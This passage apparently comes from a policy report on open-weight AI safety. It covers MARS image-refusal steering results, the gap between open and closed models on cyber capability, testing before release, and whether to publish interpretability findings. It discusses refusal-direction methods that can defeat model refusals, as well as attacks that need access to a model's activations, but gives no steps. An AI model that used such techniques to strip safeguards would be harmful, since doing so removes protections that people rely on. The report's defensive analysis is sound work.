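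The main difficulty is that any image, safe or not, can push activations toward refusal. Suppose text that the model answers scores about 0 along the direction, while safe images score 4 and unsafe ones 6. Both kinds of image then look dangerous compared with text. D'Incà and colleagues therefore run randomly coloured images through the model and subtract their average activation from that of each new image. If that average scores 5, safe images now score −1 and unsafe ones 1. Their method, MARS, steers toward refusal only when the corrected score is positive. Without the correction, Molmo2 refused 99% of safe images.

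The table compares each model before and after steering. The accuracy column is for MMMU, a collection of exam questions with pictures.

| Model | Unsafe images refused | Safe images refused | Accuracy on exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18% → 43% | 0.1% → 1.3% | 39.8% → 39.8% |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2% → 68% | 0.1% → 7.3% | 50.1% → 50.1% |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 11% → 70% | 0.5% → 10.3% | 51.3% → 51.4% |
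| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14% → 79% | 0.1% → 2.2% | 50.8% → 50.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 23% → 51% | 0.1% → 0.6% | 50.8% → 38.2% |

Steering also increased refusals of jailbreaks that combine images with text, from 17–65% to 59–99.5%. Refusals of unsafe videos with harmless-looking prompts rose from 5–29% to 12–88% in the four models tested, with InternVL improving least.

Some of the drawbacks are substantial. Qwen3.5 lost about a quarter of its correct answers on the exam questions, a loss that D'Incà and colleagues describe as modest over-refusal. If one image in a thousand were unsafe, InternVL would refuse about 700 unsafe images and 103,000 safe ones in every million.

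These results show that the same method can extend refusal from text to images in several model families, so developers don't have to collect unsafe images. Each model's direction comes from its own language model, so the results don't involve transfer between families.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The potential harm from a model without refusals depends on what it can do. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. According to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), this gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

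AISI's July estimate covers only cyber capabilities. It puts open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. On short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, matched closed models released four months earlier. In longer simulated attacks, it matched one released almost seven months earlier. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber gap at 6 to 7 months, using a newer Z.ai model.

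A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models" on cyber tasks. AISI had recorded some of its largest jumps in cyber ability in two closed models that April, and it doesn't claim that open-weight models will match them on the same schedule. It treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare.

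The evidence for the three defences above comes mainly from models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, which are much smaller than the leading open-weight models. It is not known whether the defences would work in the models that concern AISI.

### Testing before release

A US executive order issued in June 2026 set up a voluntary programme in which developers submit advanced models for government review. Officials told companies in August that open-weight models would be exempt, according to unnamed sources cited by The Straits Times (*China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for mandatory reviews of both open and closed models. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, argues that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and become outdated almost immediately.

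The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes protecting AI companies from antitrust law when they cooperate on security. In return, the companies would release open-weight models on a regular schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the US government to make safer open-weight models a national priority, noting that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese.

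AISI and CAISI test open-weight models after release. This can warn defenders, but nobody can withdraw a model at that point. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help after publication, but only at certain chokepoints.

A test that only counts how often a model refuses measures a safeguard that users may be able to remove, so evaluators also need to measure what the model can do when it doesn't refuse.

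Open release has benefits that a test of dangerous abilities would not measure. AISI points to private hosting, adaptation to specific tasks, and safety research that requires access to the weights. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. A critic in the same article replies that attackers adapt faster than defenders.

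### Publishing interpretability findings

These proposals mostly concern releasing models, not research on how models work. AISI's list of ways to reduce the risk covers training, safeguards, auditing and access, but not the publication of interpretability findings. In practice, researchers decide for themselves whether to publish such findings.

Xie and colleagues say their work doesn't significantly increase practical risks, because their attack needs access to a model's activations, which they call an unrealistically strong assumption. This argument is reasonable for closed models, but every user of an open-weight model has that access. Their conclusion may still be right, since those users can study the model themselves. Chhabra and colleagues acknowledge that malicious users could exploit interpretability research, including their own method, and hope that future work will reduce the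 danger. Neither group measured how much publishing its work would help an attacker.

The case for publishing is fairly strong when a finding mainly explains a mechanism. Arditi and colleagues published a method for finding refusal directions and showed that it could be used to defeat refusals. DeepRefusal, SPECTRA and MARS are defences that build on this method, and they would have been harder to develop if it had been kept secret. The case is weaker for ready-made tools and altered models, because they give more help to people who couldn't have done the work themselves and add little to what other researchers can learn from the paper.
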